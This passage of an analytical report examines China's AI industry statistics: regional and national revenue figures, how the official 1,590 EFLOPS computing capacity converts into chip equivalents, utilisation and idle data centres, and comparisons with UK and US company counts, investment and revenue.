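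Yet Shandong's 6.7 billion yuan from models is large enough to be consistent with the national estimate of 91 billion, since the province has a tenth of the industry and the best-known developers of general-purpose models are in other regions. This holds only if Shandong and CAICT include the same things. Both probably count installation and custom work as well as fees for using a model. The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax would be the most useful check, since selling models is their main business. If their combined revenue were a very small part of the 91 billion yuan, most revenue from models would have to come from large cloud companies and installation work.

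Shandong's model revenue roughly doubled, which also supports CAICT's finding of growth, but CAICT reports that revenue in the national model layer nearly tripled. If both figures are right, developers elsewhere grew faster than Shandong's, which is plausible for companies selling general-purpose models to the whole country.

The figures are least detailed for devices. CAICT's application layer includes part of the revenue from AI phones, computers and connected cars, but neither CAICT nor the five regions have published a separate amount for these devices. Company accounts would not show how much device revenue to attribute to AI either, because the AI features in a phone have no separate price.

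### Revenue without profit

The 1.2 trillion yuan figure measures sales, so it does not show whether the industry makes money. A company that sells a service for 100 million yuan adds 100 million to the total whether the service cost 50 million or 300 million to provide. Sales in the model layer can therefore grow fast while developers make large losses, especially when they cut prices to win customers.

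Shanghai is the only one of the five regions with an official profit figure, and that figure is a growth rate. China Daily reported that profit at the city's larger AI companies rose 65 percent in the first quarter of 2025, while their total "industrial value" rose 29 percent. If "industrial value" means sales, profit per yuan of sales rose by about 28 percent (1.65 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.28). The article doesn't give the amount of profit, so the profit margin itself can't be calculated. It could have risen from 1 percent to 1.3 percent, for example, or from 5 percent to 6.4 percent.

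The figure also covers only companies with at least 20 million yuan in annual sales. This excludes many start-ups that spend heavily on research before they have many customers, and such companies are more likely to lose money. Shanghai's AI industry as a whole therefore probably had a lower profit margin than the companies in the figure.

Public money pays for some of the sales. Shanghai gives start-ups coupons for computing, models and training data, worth up to 1 million yuan for each type, and suppliers record revenue when start-ups use them. Shandong had spent nearly 100 million yuan on a similar scheme by December 2026, according to Qilu Evening News. That is less than 0.1 percent of the province's AI revenue in 2025, so the coupons hardly affect the total. Government bodies and state-owned companies also buy AI systems directly. That spending could be much larger, but none of the regional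 totals separates it from sales to private customers.

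## What 1,590 EFLOPS means in chips and usable computing

The 1,590 EFLOPS that MIIT announced equals the combined rated speed of about 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts often use as a yardstick for AI computing. The conversion holds only if the figure was measured at 16-bit precision, which MIIT did not mention in January. Real programs probably get less than half the rated speed, and perhaps only about a fifth.

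### Numerical precision

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The 32-bit format (FP32) stores pi as 3.1415927, the 16-bit format (FP16) as 3.140625 and a common 8-bit format (FP8) as 3.25. Weather and physics simulations usually need 32 or 64 bits. AI models work well with less precise numbers, so developers mostly train and run them in 16 bits or fewer.

Shorter numbers take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them each second. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 teraflops (trillion operations per second) in FP32, 989 in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8. The gap between FP32 and FP16 is so large because the FP32 rating excludes the H100's special circuits for matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates AI work. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 teraflops in FP16 "with sparsity", a mode that saves time when half of a model's numbers are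 zero. Most comparisons use the lower, "dense" rating of 989.

A data centre with 1,000 H100s therefore has a capacity of 0.07, 1 or 2 EFLOPS, depending on the precision. You need to know the precision to convert a capacity figure into a number of chips or compare it safely with another figure.

The National Data Administration, a separate government agency, specified the precision in June 2026. Its annual report on digital China put AI capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million PFLOPS, labelled FP16, according to Huanqiu's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, so this is the same 1,590 EFLOPS that MIIT announced. English versions can omit the label. For example, CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gave the figure in PFLOPS without stating the precision.

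### Which machines the figure covers

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which has the clearest official definitions, describes computing power as a capability of servers in data centres, which excludes phones, laptops and cars. The total is the sum of general computing, supercomputing and intelligent computing. The plan's glossary lists the chips used for intelligent computing as GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs. GPUs do many calculations in parallel, FPGAs can be reconfigured after manufacture, and ASICs are designed for one kind of work, such as AI.

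The definition sets no age limit or minimum speed for chips. A chip from 2021 counts at its full rated speed for as long as it stays in service, and small chips that can only run models count alongside chips that can also train them.

Estimates also differ in whether they cover equipment in working data centres or all the equipment that manufacturers have shipped. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023) put total computing in 2022 at 180 EFLOPS on the first basis and 302 EFLOPS on the second, which covered six years of server shipments. MIIT reports AI capacity alongside counts of racks and clusters in use, so the 1,590 EFLOPS most likely follows the first basis and excludes chips in warehouses. It is less clear how completely the figure covers data centres that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance run for themselves.

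### From EFLOPS to chips

Dividing the national capacity by one chip's rated speed gives the equivalent number of chips. For the H100:

1.59 × 10^21 ÷ 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.61 million chips

The result depends heavily on the chip:

| Chip | Rated FP16 speed (teraflops) | Number equal to 1,590 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1.6 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 780 | 2.0 million |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 5.1 million |
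| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 10.7 million |

The Ascend speed comes from Huawei's rating of 300 petaflops for a system of 384 chips. Nvidia made the H20 for China and kept it slow enough to satisfy US export rules. China's real stock is a mixture of these chips and many others, so the number of physical chips is certainly more than 1.6 million and probably several times that.

The figure is implausible if read as FP32. China would need almost 24 million H100s, at 67 teraflops each, to reach it. Chinese buyers took about 2.7 million AI accelerator cards of all kinds in 2024, according to IDC data in CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). Buying 24 million at that rate would take nearly nine years, and all of them would have to be top-end chips that the US did not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

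The same data are the best available guide to how much of the stock is Chinese. Domestic suppliers shipped more than 820,000 cards in 2024 and had 30 percent of the market, up from 15 percent in 2023, so most of the cards that China bought in those two years were foreign. The domestic share of capacity could be quite different from the share of cards. If all the foreign cards sold in 2024 were H20s, domestic suppliers would have provided 47 percent of the capacity sold that year at an average of 300 teraflops per domestic card, or about 31 percent at an average of 150 teraflops.

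The domestic share has very likely risen since then. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reported that Chinese firms were increasingly turning to domestic suppliers, and that Moore Threads had sold its main AI chip to computing centres in Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou. In July 2026 the server maker Sugon exhibited a cluster of 100,000 cards, the first produced domestically according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Neither article gives the domestic share of all chips in use.

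### The goal of 300 EFLOPS

MIIT's 2023 plan set a goal of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025. That goal and the 1,590 EFLOPS figure measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that China beat its goal more than five times over.

The goal covers all three kinds of computing, and AI was to provide only 35 percent of it, or 105 EFLOPS. The plan's annex has a target for each year:

| Year | Total computing (EFLOPS) | AI share | AI computing, calculated (EFLOPS) |
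|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 220 | 25% | 55 |
| 2024 | 260 | 30% | 78 |
| 2025 | 300 | 35% | 105 |

Dividing 1,590 by 105 gives an even better result, about 15 times the goal, but the comparison is still wrong because the two figures use different precisions. The plan does not name a precision, but its glossary strongly suggests 32-bit. It equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, or 500,000 ordinary server processors. The Tianhe-2A has a rated peak of about 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision and about 200 at 32-bit, so five of them make 1 EFLOPS only at 32-bit.

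The older statistics seem to use the same basis. At the end of 2024, China had 280 EFLOPS in total and 90 EFLOPS of AI computing, according to MIIT data cited by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). That was slightly ahead of the plan for the year. But Gu (2025) reported that IDC and Inspur put AI capacity in 2024 at 725.3 EFLOPS, and MIIT itself gave 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025. China cannot have multiplied its AI computing by eight in three months, so MIIT must have changed its basis.

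A switch from FP32 to FP16 would explain a gap of about this size. The FP16 rating is roughly 15 times the FP32 rating for an H100, 16 times for an A100 and 3.4 times for an H20, so a mixed stock of chips could easily have an overall ratio of eight.

Multiplying the goal of 105 EFLOPS by that ratio (725.3 ÷ 90, or 8.06) gives roughly 850 EFLOPS in FP16, a fairer figure for comparison. By this rough conversion, China finished 2025 with a little under twice the AI computing that the plan called for.

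The mix-up was already easy to make in July 2025. In an article on Shanghai's AI industry, China Daily restated the national goal as 300 exaflops of "supercomputing power", then reported that Shanghai alone would have over 100 EFLOPS of "smart computing" by the end of the year. That is about 6 percent of the 1,590 EFLOPS, but a reader comparing the article's two figures would naturally conclude that Shanghai was about to have a third of the country's computing.

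### The capacity series since 2024

The figures for AI computing from 2025 onwards form a usable series, provided the older 90 EFLOPS stays out of it.

| End of | AI capacity (EFLOPS) | Source of the figure | Precision stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 90 | MIIT, older basis | No |
| 2024 | 725.3 | IDC and Inspur | No |
| March 2025 | 748 | MIIT | No |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | FP16 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | MIIT and National Data Administration | FP16 |
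| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | No |
| July 2026 | About 2,450 | National Data Administration | No |

Vice Minister Xiong Jijun announced the mid-2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS at a computing conference that August, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), and CAICT's November report labeled it FP16. Vice Minister Zhang announced the March 2026 figure of 1,882 EFLOPS in April. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) left out the precision, but China Electronics News labeled the figure FP16. For the June 2026 figure of 2,185 EFLOPS, China Information News gave both the precision and MIIT's growth rate of 177 percent. Since 2,185 is 2.77 times 788, MIIT must have calculated the growth from the unrevised mid-2025 figure.

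There are two official totals for June 2026. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, gave a total of 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS), up 50.9 percent since the end of 2025. That increase implies 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, which matches MIIT's figure, but the two June totals differ by 215 EFLOPS. Hu may have had data from more sites, or later data.

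The July figure in *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* (2026) seems to belong with Hu's. It is 2 percent higher than Hu's 2,400, whereas comparing it with MIIT's 2,185 would imply growth of 12 percent in a single month.

### Does the jump in late 2025 fit the supply of chips?

MIIT's total rose by 40 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2025 and then by 802 in the second half. To add 802 EFLOPS, data centres would have had to switch on about 810,000 H100s, 1 million Ascend 910Cs or 5.4 million H20s in six months.

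By IDC's figures, capacity grew 74.1 percent in 2024 to 725.3 EFLOPS, an increase of about 309 EFLOPS, and Chinese buyers took 2.7 million cards. Dividing the increase by the number of cards gives about 114 teraflops each, a believable average for a mixture of H20s, domestic chips and small cards for running models. At the same average, the capacity added in the second half of 2025 would have needed 7 million cards, five times the 2024 rate.

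More powerful chips would reduce the number needed, but a million Ascend 910Cs in six months is still two and a half times the rate at which all domestic suppliers combined shipped cards in 2024. Domestic output was growing quickly, however, and companies may also have bought H20s before the US restricted their export in April 2025 and switched them on later in the year.

Beijing's figures support the idea that much of the growth was real. The city added 38 EFLOPS in 2025 and finished the year with 60, according to *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan*. That implies it started with 22 EFLOPS and grew 173 percent. CAICT's November report put the city's capacity at 33 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, which would reduce the growth to 82 percent. National capacity grew 119 percent over the year, from IDC's figure of 725 EFLOPS to MIIT's 1,590.

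There are also signs that MIIT began to count more sites. Around September 2025, ten provincial-level regions, including Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong, finished connecting to the national computing platform, according to GMT8 Press' *As of the end of June this year, the scale of China's* (2025). MIIT's automated monitoring system runs on this platform. If the ministry had previously relied on incomplete returns from these regions, connecting them would have raised the total without any new chips.

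The number of racks, the cabinets that hold servers, suggests the same thing. China had over 6.5 million standard racks in use in 2022 and 10.85 million by June 2025, an average increase of about 870,000 every six months. In the second half of 2025 the number rose by 2.88 million, to 13.73 million. Racks hold ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so a surge in AI construction alone would not obviously explain why the rate more than tripled. Wider statistical coverage would raise both the rack count and the computing power figure.

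IDC's forecast of 43 percent growth in 2025 would have brought capacity to 1,037 EFLOPS, about 550 EFLOPS below the official figure of 1,590. As late as August 2025, the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) gave a similar expectation.

The 2026 figures allow a rough estimate of how much a wider count might have added. MIIT's total rose by 595 EFLOPS in the first half of the year. If data centres installed no more than that in the second half of 2025, at least 207 of the 802 EFLOPS reported for that period came from something other than new chips. Adding 207 EFLOPS to the mid-2025 figure would lower MIIT's growth rate for the year to June 2026 from 177 to about 120 percent. On Hu's series, however, capacity rose by 810 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026, so the late-2025 increase looks like the start of faster growth, which would explain it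 without a wider count.

The most likely explanation is a mix of real construction and wider coverage, but MIIT has announced no change in what it counts. Growth rates that start from December 2025 or later avoid the problem.

### From rated speed to useful work

A chip reaches its rated speed only when all its circuits are constantly multiplying numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. Engineers measure how much of the rated speed is used with model FLOPS utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations a training run needs divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time.

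CAICT's November report, based on a survey of industry practice, found that MFU is generally low and that 40 to 50 percent counts as fairly good. A few operators exceeded 50 percent under particular conditions.

China Mobile's AI centre in Harbin, which CAICT describes as the largest single cluster of any telecoms operator in the world, has a rated speed of 6.93 EFLOPS. Training a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The cluster would finish in 60 days at its rated speed, but would need 150 days at an MFU of 40 percent.

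Communication between chips causes part of the loss. Large models do not fit on one chip, so thousands of chips have to exchange results after each step, and the slowest connection delays the rest. According to CAICT, Moore Threads' system kept 91 percent of the ideal speed when it spread training over a cluster, equivalent to 1,000 machines doing the work of 910. CAICT puts good clusters generally above 90 percent, and clusters with poorer networks lose more speed.

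Software can matter more than either the network or the rating. Engineers at China Telecom tuned the DeepSeek 671B model for a cluster of Huawei chips in Guangdong and raised each card's output to between 2.5 and 4.3 times its earlier level, without changing the cluster's capacity in EFLOPS. Nvidia's chips have an advantage here because most AI software was written for them first.

FP16 speed is also a rather poor measure of a chip's value for running finished models. CAICT notes that this work depends heavily on memory and data transfer speed, and less on raw calculation. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's FP16 speed, but it has more memory and reads it faster. Ten H20s can therefore answer many more questions than one and a half H100s, although both groups have the same teraflops. If H20s make up a large part of China's stock, converting it to H100-equivalents probably understates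 its capacity to run models.

Mixed hardware causes further losses. A computing pool that China Mobile runs in Shandong has 1,024 cards from the same maker, 304 of one generation and 720 of an older one. A training job spread evenly across both would run at the pace of the older cards. Combining cards from different makers is harder still because each maker has its own software. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告*, published in April 2026, lists differences between machines at separate sites, network bottlenecks and mismatches between supply and demand as growing constraints on the industry.

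The age of the chips has a similar effect. The AI computing centre in Wuhan opened in May 2021 and has a total of 400 petaflops, the rated speed of about 510 Ascend 910Cs. If the centre still uses many of its original chips, it needs more chips and more electricity to reach that total than it would with 910Cs.

### Large clusters and small sites

Together, the 42 large clusters that MIIT counted at the end of 2025 have at least 420,000 AI chips. How much of the national capacity this represents depends on the chip:

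| If each cluster had | 42 clusters (EFLOPS) | Share of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H20s | 62 | 4% |
| 10,000 Ascend 910Cs | 328 | 21% |
| 10,000 H100s | 415 | 26% |
| The capacity of China Mobile's Harbin centre | 291 | 18% |

These are low estimates because 10,000 chips is the minimum for a cluster. To hold half of the national capacity, the 42 clusters would need to average about 24,000 Ascend 910Cs each. That is possible, especially if a few are very large, but MIIT has not published their sizes. By June 2026 there were 52 such clusters, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

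Regional figures also suggest that China's capacity is spread over many places:

| Place | AI capacity (EFLOPS) | Share of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Hohhot | About 120 | 7.5% |
| Shanghai | 100 | 6.3% |
| Jiangsu | 65.5 | 4.1% |
| Beijing | 60 | 3.8% |
| Shandong | At most 20.4 | 1.3% |

Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125 EFLOPS, 96 percent of it for AI, China Information News reported in June 2026. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) counts 284 data centres in the province. The five places make up less than a quarter of the national figure, assuming all their figures are for FP16. The table omits large computing regions such as Hebei, Guangdong and Guizhou, which could account for the rest, but a fuller breakdown would help confirm this.

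Hu said that nearly 90 percent of AI capacity was in the eight "national hub nodes" in June 2026. The hubs cover much of the country, including the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, as well as Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, so the capacity is less concentrated than the figure suggests. The boundaries also seem to have changed. CAICT's November report put the hubs' capacity at 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025, 80.8 percent of it for AI. That is 174 EFLOPS of AI capacity, or 23 percent of MIIT's total at the time. A rise from 23 to 90 percent in 15 months is hard to believe unless the earlier figure covered only certain data-centre zones and Hu's covered whole regions.

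Many other centres are much smaller. Shandong has 22 provincial AI computing centres of more than 100 petaflops each, according to China Daily's *Intelligent computing industry reaches new heights in Shandong* (2025). A centre of 100 petaflops is equivalent to about 100 H100s. In Wuxi, a city platform combined 20 centres, some outside the city, for a total of 3,555 petaflops, an average of 178 each.

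CAICT considers centres of this size adequate for running models and for adapting those with tens of billions of parameters or fewer. Training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters from scratch requires a cluster of 10,000 chips or more. Ten small centres with 1,000 chips each add as much to the national total as one 10,000-chip cluster, but a developer cannot easily combine them. China Unicom has trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart at more than 95 percent of a single cluster's efficiency, but this was a technical trial over specially designed connections, which most small centres do not have.

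### Idle centres and rising demand

MIIT published only one national rate with its June 2026 capacity figure, a rack occupancy rate (上架率 in Chinese) of 71.4 percent. This is the share of rack space that has servers in it, although Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) called it the "overall utilization rate of computing facilities".

Rack occupancy measures the share of racks that hold equipment, not how much that equipment is used, so a full rack can sit idle all day. Multiplying 2,185 EFLOPS by 71.4 percent is also a mistake, because empty racks contain no chips and are therefore not counted in the 2,185. The occupancy rate covers ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. It is still useful for planning, and in its 2023 plan MIIT asked for closer scrutiny of new projects in regions where occupancy was below 50 percent.

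CAICT's November report is the best official evidence that some centres are partly idle. CAICT found that operators' use of their AI centres varied widely and that local centres led by state-owned companies, in particular, had room for improvement. It also described a tendency towards "emphasising construction and neglecting operation". Local governments built early because a computing centre could attract AI companies and counted towards their plans, but many had no clear customers in mind.

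CAICT gave no national rate for idle chips, but its report includes some busy centres. One in Ningbo had more than 80 percent of its computing in use, and one in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, passed 80 percent within three months of offering DeepSeek's models. CAICT chose both as successes, so they are a better guide to what a well-run centre can achieve than to the average.

The main reply to the concern about idle centres is that demand has since caught up. In its January 2026 report, CAICT described computing resources as "increasingly tight". By July, Chinese users and companies were processing several hundred trillion tokens a day, according to China Information News. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) reported that in September IDC and Inspur attributed a further surge to AI agents, which use far more tokens than a chatbot because they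 take many steps to complete each task.

A rough calculation shows that this demand is now large compared with the country's capacity. Assume 300 trillion tokens a day and models that use 30 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter:

300 × 10^12 × 2 × 30 × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations a day

Spread over 24 hours, this is about 208 EFLOPS, or 10 percent of the rated capacity in June 2026. But chips generating text often run far below their rated speed. If they averaged 20 percent of that speed, the work would need machines rated at about 1,040 EFLOPS, nearly half of the national total, excluding training. Using smaller models, or reusing text a model has already processed, would reduce this considerably.

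Shortages and idle chips can exist at the same time. In February 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model became popular, an average of 13 percent of requests to it failed across 11 Chinese cloud platforms that CAICT monitored. By September, fewer than 1 percent failed. Customers wanted a reliable service on a large platform, and a half-empty centre in another province with unfamiliar chips was not much help to them. Higher demand, particularly for running models, will fill some of these centres, because running a model needs fewer chips in one place than training one does. It won't make the other centres suitable for training large models.

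Officials still regard usage as a problem. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said in September 2026 that policymakers' attention had moved from building facilities to whether companies could find and use them, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Zhong Zhihong, MIIT's chief engineer, listed more efficient use of computing among the ministry's next steps.

### From peak to delivered computing

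Three rates turn the 1,590 EFLOPS into an estimate of delivered computing: the share of chips in working order, the share of time that those chips have a job, and the share of rated speed that they reach during the job. With illustrative values of 90, 60 and 40 percent:

1,590 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 343 EFLOPS

Over a year this would be about 1.1 × 10^28 operations, compared with a theoretical maximum of 5 × 10^28. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

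| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in working order | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Time with a job | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Speed reached during the job | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Delivered computing (EFLOPS) | 101 | 343 | 642 |
| Share of rated capacity | 6% | 22% | 40% |

The speed values in the middle and high columns match the range CAICT considers good for training, and the time with a job in the high column is close to what the Ningbo centre reports. The other values are assumptions. The middle column may be somewhat generous, since CAICT also says most clusters fall short of 40 percent.

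Under the middle assumptions, raising the share of time that chips spend running jobs from 60 to 80 percent would deliver another 114 EFLOPS. To get the same gain by building, China would have to install about 530 EFLOPS of new capacity, equivalent to more than half a million H100s.

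## Comparing the figures with those of other countries

By CAICT's count, China has about 15 percent of the world's AI companies. It has less than 5 percent of those that newly raised private money in 2025, and Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing. The United States has no official total comparable to China's 1.2 trillion yuan, so revenue comparisons have to use figures from individual companies.

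### China's share depends on what is counted

China Daily reported that CAICT put China's 6,600 AI companies at 15 percent of the world total in June 2026. That implies about 44,000 companies worldwide, or between 42,600 and 45,500 allowing for rounding in the percentage. Roughly 37,000 of them would be outside China. Neither the August statement nor CAICT's January report gives a count for the US.

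The best-known alternative is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics. It uses data from the research company Quid on companies that have raised more than 1.5 million dollars. Quid finds them by searching for keywords in company descriptions and websites, according to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026).

| What is counted | Counted by | China | World | China's share |
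|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models released by July 2025 | World AI Conference | 1,509 | 3,755 | 40% |
| AI unicorns, July 2025 | CAICT | 71 | 271 | 26% |
| AI companies, June 2026 | CAICT | 6,600 | About 44,000 | 15% |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | Stanford HAI | 161 | 3,499 | 4.6% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 (billion dollars) | Stanford HAI | 12.4 | 344.7 | 3.6% |

China's share of models is high partly because one developer can release many of them. Quid's count of newly funded companies covers one year, so it can be compared only with the growth of CAICT's count, and only loosely. CAICT's count rose by about 1,500 between July 2025 and June 2026, nine times the number of Chinese companies that Quid recorded as newly funded in 2025. Most of the companies that CAICT added had therefore raised little outside money, or had raised money in deals that Quid did not record.

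### The UK counts almost as many companies as China

The UK is the most useful comparison because its government publishes its method. Its *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) found 5,862 AI companies in 2024, with revenue of £23.9 billion, value added of £11.8 billion and 86,139 employees. The series now runs to 2025, according to the government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study* page.

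Perspective Economics, a consultancy, led the work in four steps:

1. The researchers defined what belongs. Companies that build AI infrastructure, develop AI products or provide AI services are in, and companies that only use other people's AI are out.
2. They searched websites, news, social media, and academic and official sources, using language models to decide which companies fitted the definition.
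3. They matched those companies to the official company register and to databases of company accounts.
4. They separated "dedicated" companies, whose main revenue comes from their own AI technology, from "diversified" ones that sell AI as part of a broader business.

The study counts all of a dedicated AI company's revenue, but only a share of a diversified company's, equal to the proportion of its staff who work on AI. A company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them in AI, and revenue of £200 million therefore adds £10 million to the total. This method is crude, because AI staff may bring in far more or less than their colleagues, but it is explicit, whereas CAICT has not said how much of a diversified company's revenue it counts.

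Dedicated companies earned only £4.9 billion of the UK's £23.9 billion in AI revenue, so about 80 percent of the total depends on the staff-share estimate. Diversified companies also accounted for 96 percent of revenue growth in 2024, and Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta added the most.

The number of companies depends just as much on the rule:

| Rule | UK companies in 2024 |
|---|---|
| All companies in scope | 5,862 |
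| Dedicated companies only | 3,292 |
| At least 10 employees | 1,748 |
| At least 250 employees | 320 |

(The study prints the number of diversified companies as 2,750, but only 2,570 fits its total.)

The UK count rose by 58 percent in a year, even though the researchers had tightened their criteria because so many companies now mention AI in their marketing. Even so, according to the UK government study, 165 large companies were newly counted partly because they had started to offer AI services and partly because they referred to AI more often.

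The UK has about a twentieth of China's population, so it is unlikely to have nearly as many AI companies under the same definition. The UK's definition is probably much looser than CAICT's. Since 2013, the US has had 8.4 times as many newly funded AI companies as the UK, close to the ratio between the two economies. If the same ratio applied to all AI companies, the US would have about 49,000 under the UK's definition, more than CAICT counts in the entire world.

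So CAICT either uses a stricter rule than the UK or misses many small companies abroad. If it misses them abroad but finds them at home, China's true share of the world's AI companies is below 15 percent. Applying the UK's rule to China in the same way gives about 9,800 companies. This is probably too low because Quid's coverage of Chinese funding is incomplete.

The UK AI industry's revenue was about 31 billion dollars in 2024, compared with about 127 billion for China in CAICT's figures. China's AI industry was about four times as large by revenue, in an economy about five times as large. Value added is a better basis for comparison. The UK industry's value added of £11.8 billion was about 0.4 percent of GDP. The rough estimate for China, made by applying a range of ratios of value added to revenue to CAICT's figure, was between 0.23 and 0.45 percent. The evidence does not show that AI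 production is a larger part of China's economy than of Britain's.

Value added was 49 percent of revenue in the UK study, near the top of the 25 to 50 percent range assumed for China. A lower ratio is more likely in China because of its large sales of servers and devices.

Neither China nor the UK yet has an AI total from its national accounts. The UK's Office for National Statistics is compiling one and describes its method in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. Its thematic account is similar to the satellite account that Peng, Peng and Chen proposed for China in 2022.

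### Private investment

The US attracted 23 times as much private AI investment as China in 2025, and 12 times as many newly funded companies.

| Country | Newly funded companies, 2025 | Private investment, 2025 (billion dollars) | Newly funded companies, 2013–25 | Private investment, 2013–25 (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,953 | 285.9 | 8,909 | 757.3 |
| United Kingdom | 172 | 5.9 | 1,057 | 34.1 |
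| China | 161 | 12.4 | 1,766 | 131.8 |
| India | 108 | 4.1 | 542 | 15.4 |
| Germany | 92 | 3.9 | 486 | 17.2 |
| France | 84 | 4.4 | 552 | 15.6 |

A few very large deals make up much of the American total. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was more than three times China's private investment for the whole year.

The figures also leave out much of China's public money. Chinese governments invest through "guidance funds", which seek financial returns while serving state priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put 184 billion dollars into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private investment that Quid recorded in China from 2013 to 2025. Adding the two reduces the US lead since 2013 from 5.7 times to about 2.4 times. This comparison is rough because the periods differ and some deals may appear in both totals.

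CAICT's own figures show a smaller gap. Its January report put AI investment in the first half of 2025 at 38.1 billion dollars in the US and 3.67 billion in China, a ratio of about 10, which it called an order-of-magnitude difference. The US figure looks too low, since OpenAI's March round alone was larger. CAICT may have counted only the part of the round that investors had already paid.

For China, CAICT counted 738 disclosed investments by institutions in those six months, 73 percent of them by institutions the state does not control. Quid counted only 161 newly funded companies for the full year. Part of the difference may arise because one company can receive several investments and many of the deals may have been below 1.5 million dollars, but Quid has probably missed many Chinese deals too. The ratio of 23 is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the investment gap.

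### Why there is no American 1.2 trillion yuan

An analyst could use CAICT's three layers to calculate a US total, but Nvidia would dominate it. Nvidia reported 115.2 billion dollars of data-centre revenue for the financial year to January 2025, nearly the same period as calendar 2024. CAICT's total for the Chinese AI industry in 2024 was about 127 billion dollars, including about 44 billion for the foundation layer, which includes chips.

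Adding the rest of the American foundation layer would then count many of Nvidia's chips again, in the sales of server makers such as Dell and of cloud companies. OpenAI alone spent 16.3 billion dollars on computing in 2025, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Stanford HAI published. That spending would count once as cloud revenue and again as part of the price of OpenAI's subscriptions. Some of Nvidia's chips also go to China, so the same chips can count towards both an American total and, as part of Chinese servers, CAICT's total.

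A US total calculated using CAICT's method would therefore be several times China's, but much of the difference would come from Nvidia's prices and the length of the American supply chain. Comparing similar companies is more informative.

#### Model developers

In early 2026, OpenAI had annualised revenue of about 25 billion dollars and Anthropic about 19 billion, according to data published by Stanford HAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had 53 million dollars. Annualised revenue is revenue over a short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. For a fast-growing company, it is well above what the company earned in the previous calendar year, so these figures are not 2025 totals.

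Zhipu also does not represent China well, because much larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba develop models. A broader comparison, published in October 2026 and summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The comparison included revenue from consumer apps, access to models, work for businesses and governments, and licensing, as well as indirect income from cloud services and advertising.

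This gives a rough check on CAICT's 2025 figure for the model layer, 91 billion yuan, or about 12.7 billion dollars. Ten percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined 44 billion dollars is 4.4 billion, about a third of CAICT's figure. The six firms probably earned less than that in 2025, since the 44 billion is an early-2026 rate. Either smaller developers and installers earn most of the revenue in China's model layer, or CAICT includes work that Epoch AI does not.

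#### Chips

Comparing chip makers by the computing power they produce avoids the effect of Nvidia's high prices. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI puts Huawei's output in 2026 at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's and thinks the share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Including other Chinese suppliers would raise China's share somewhat.

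#### Capital spending

Large cloud companies' capital spending on data centres and equipment is another common measure. CAICT's January report cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the world's 11 largest cloud companies would spend 445 billion dollars in 2025, up 56 percent. CAICT does not break the total down by country. China's entire foundation layer had revenue of about 69 billion dollars that year.

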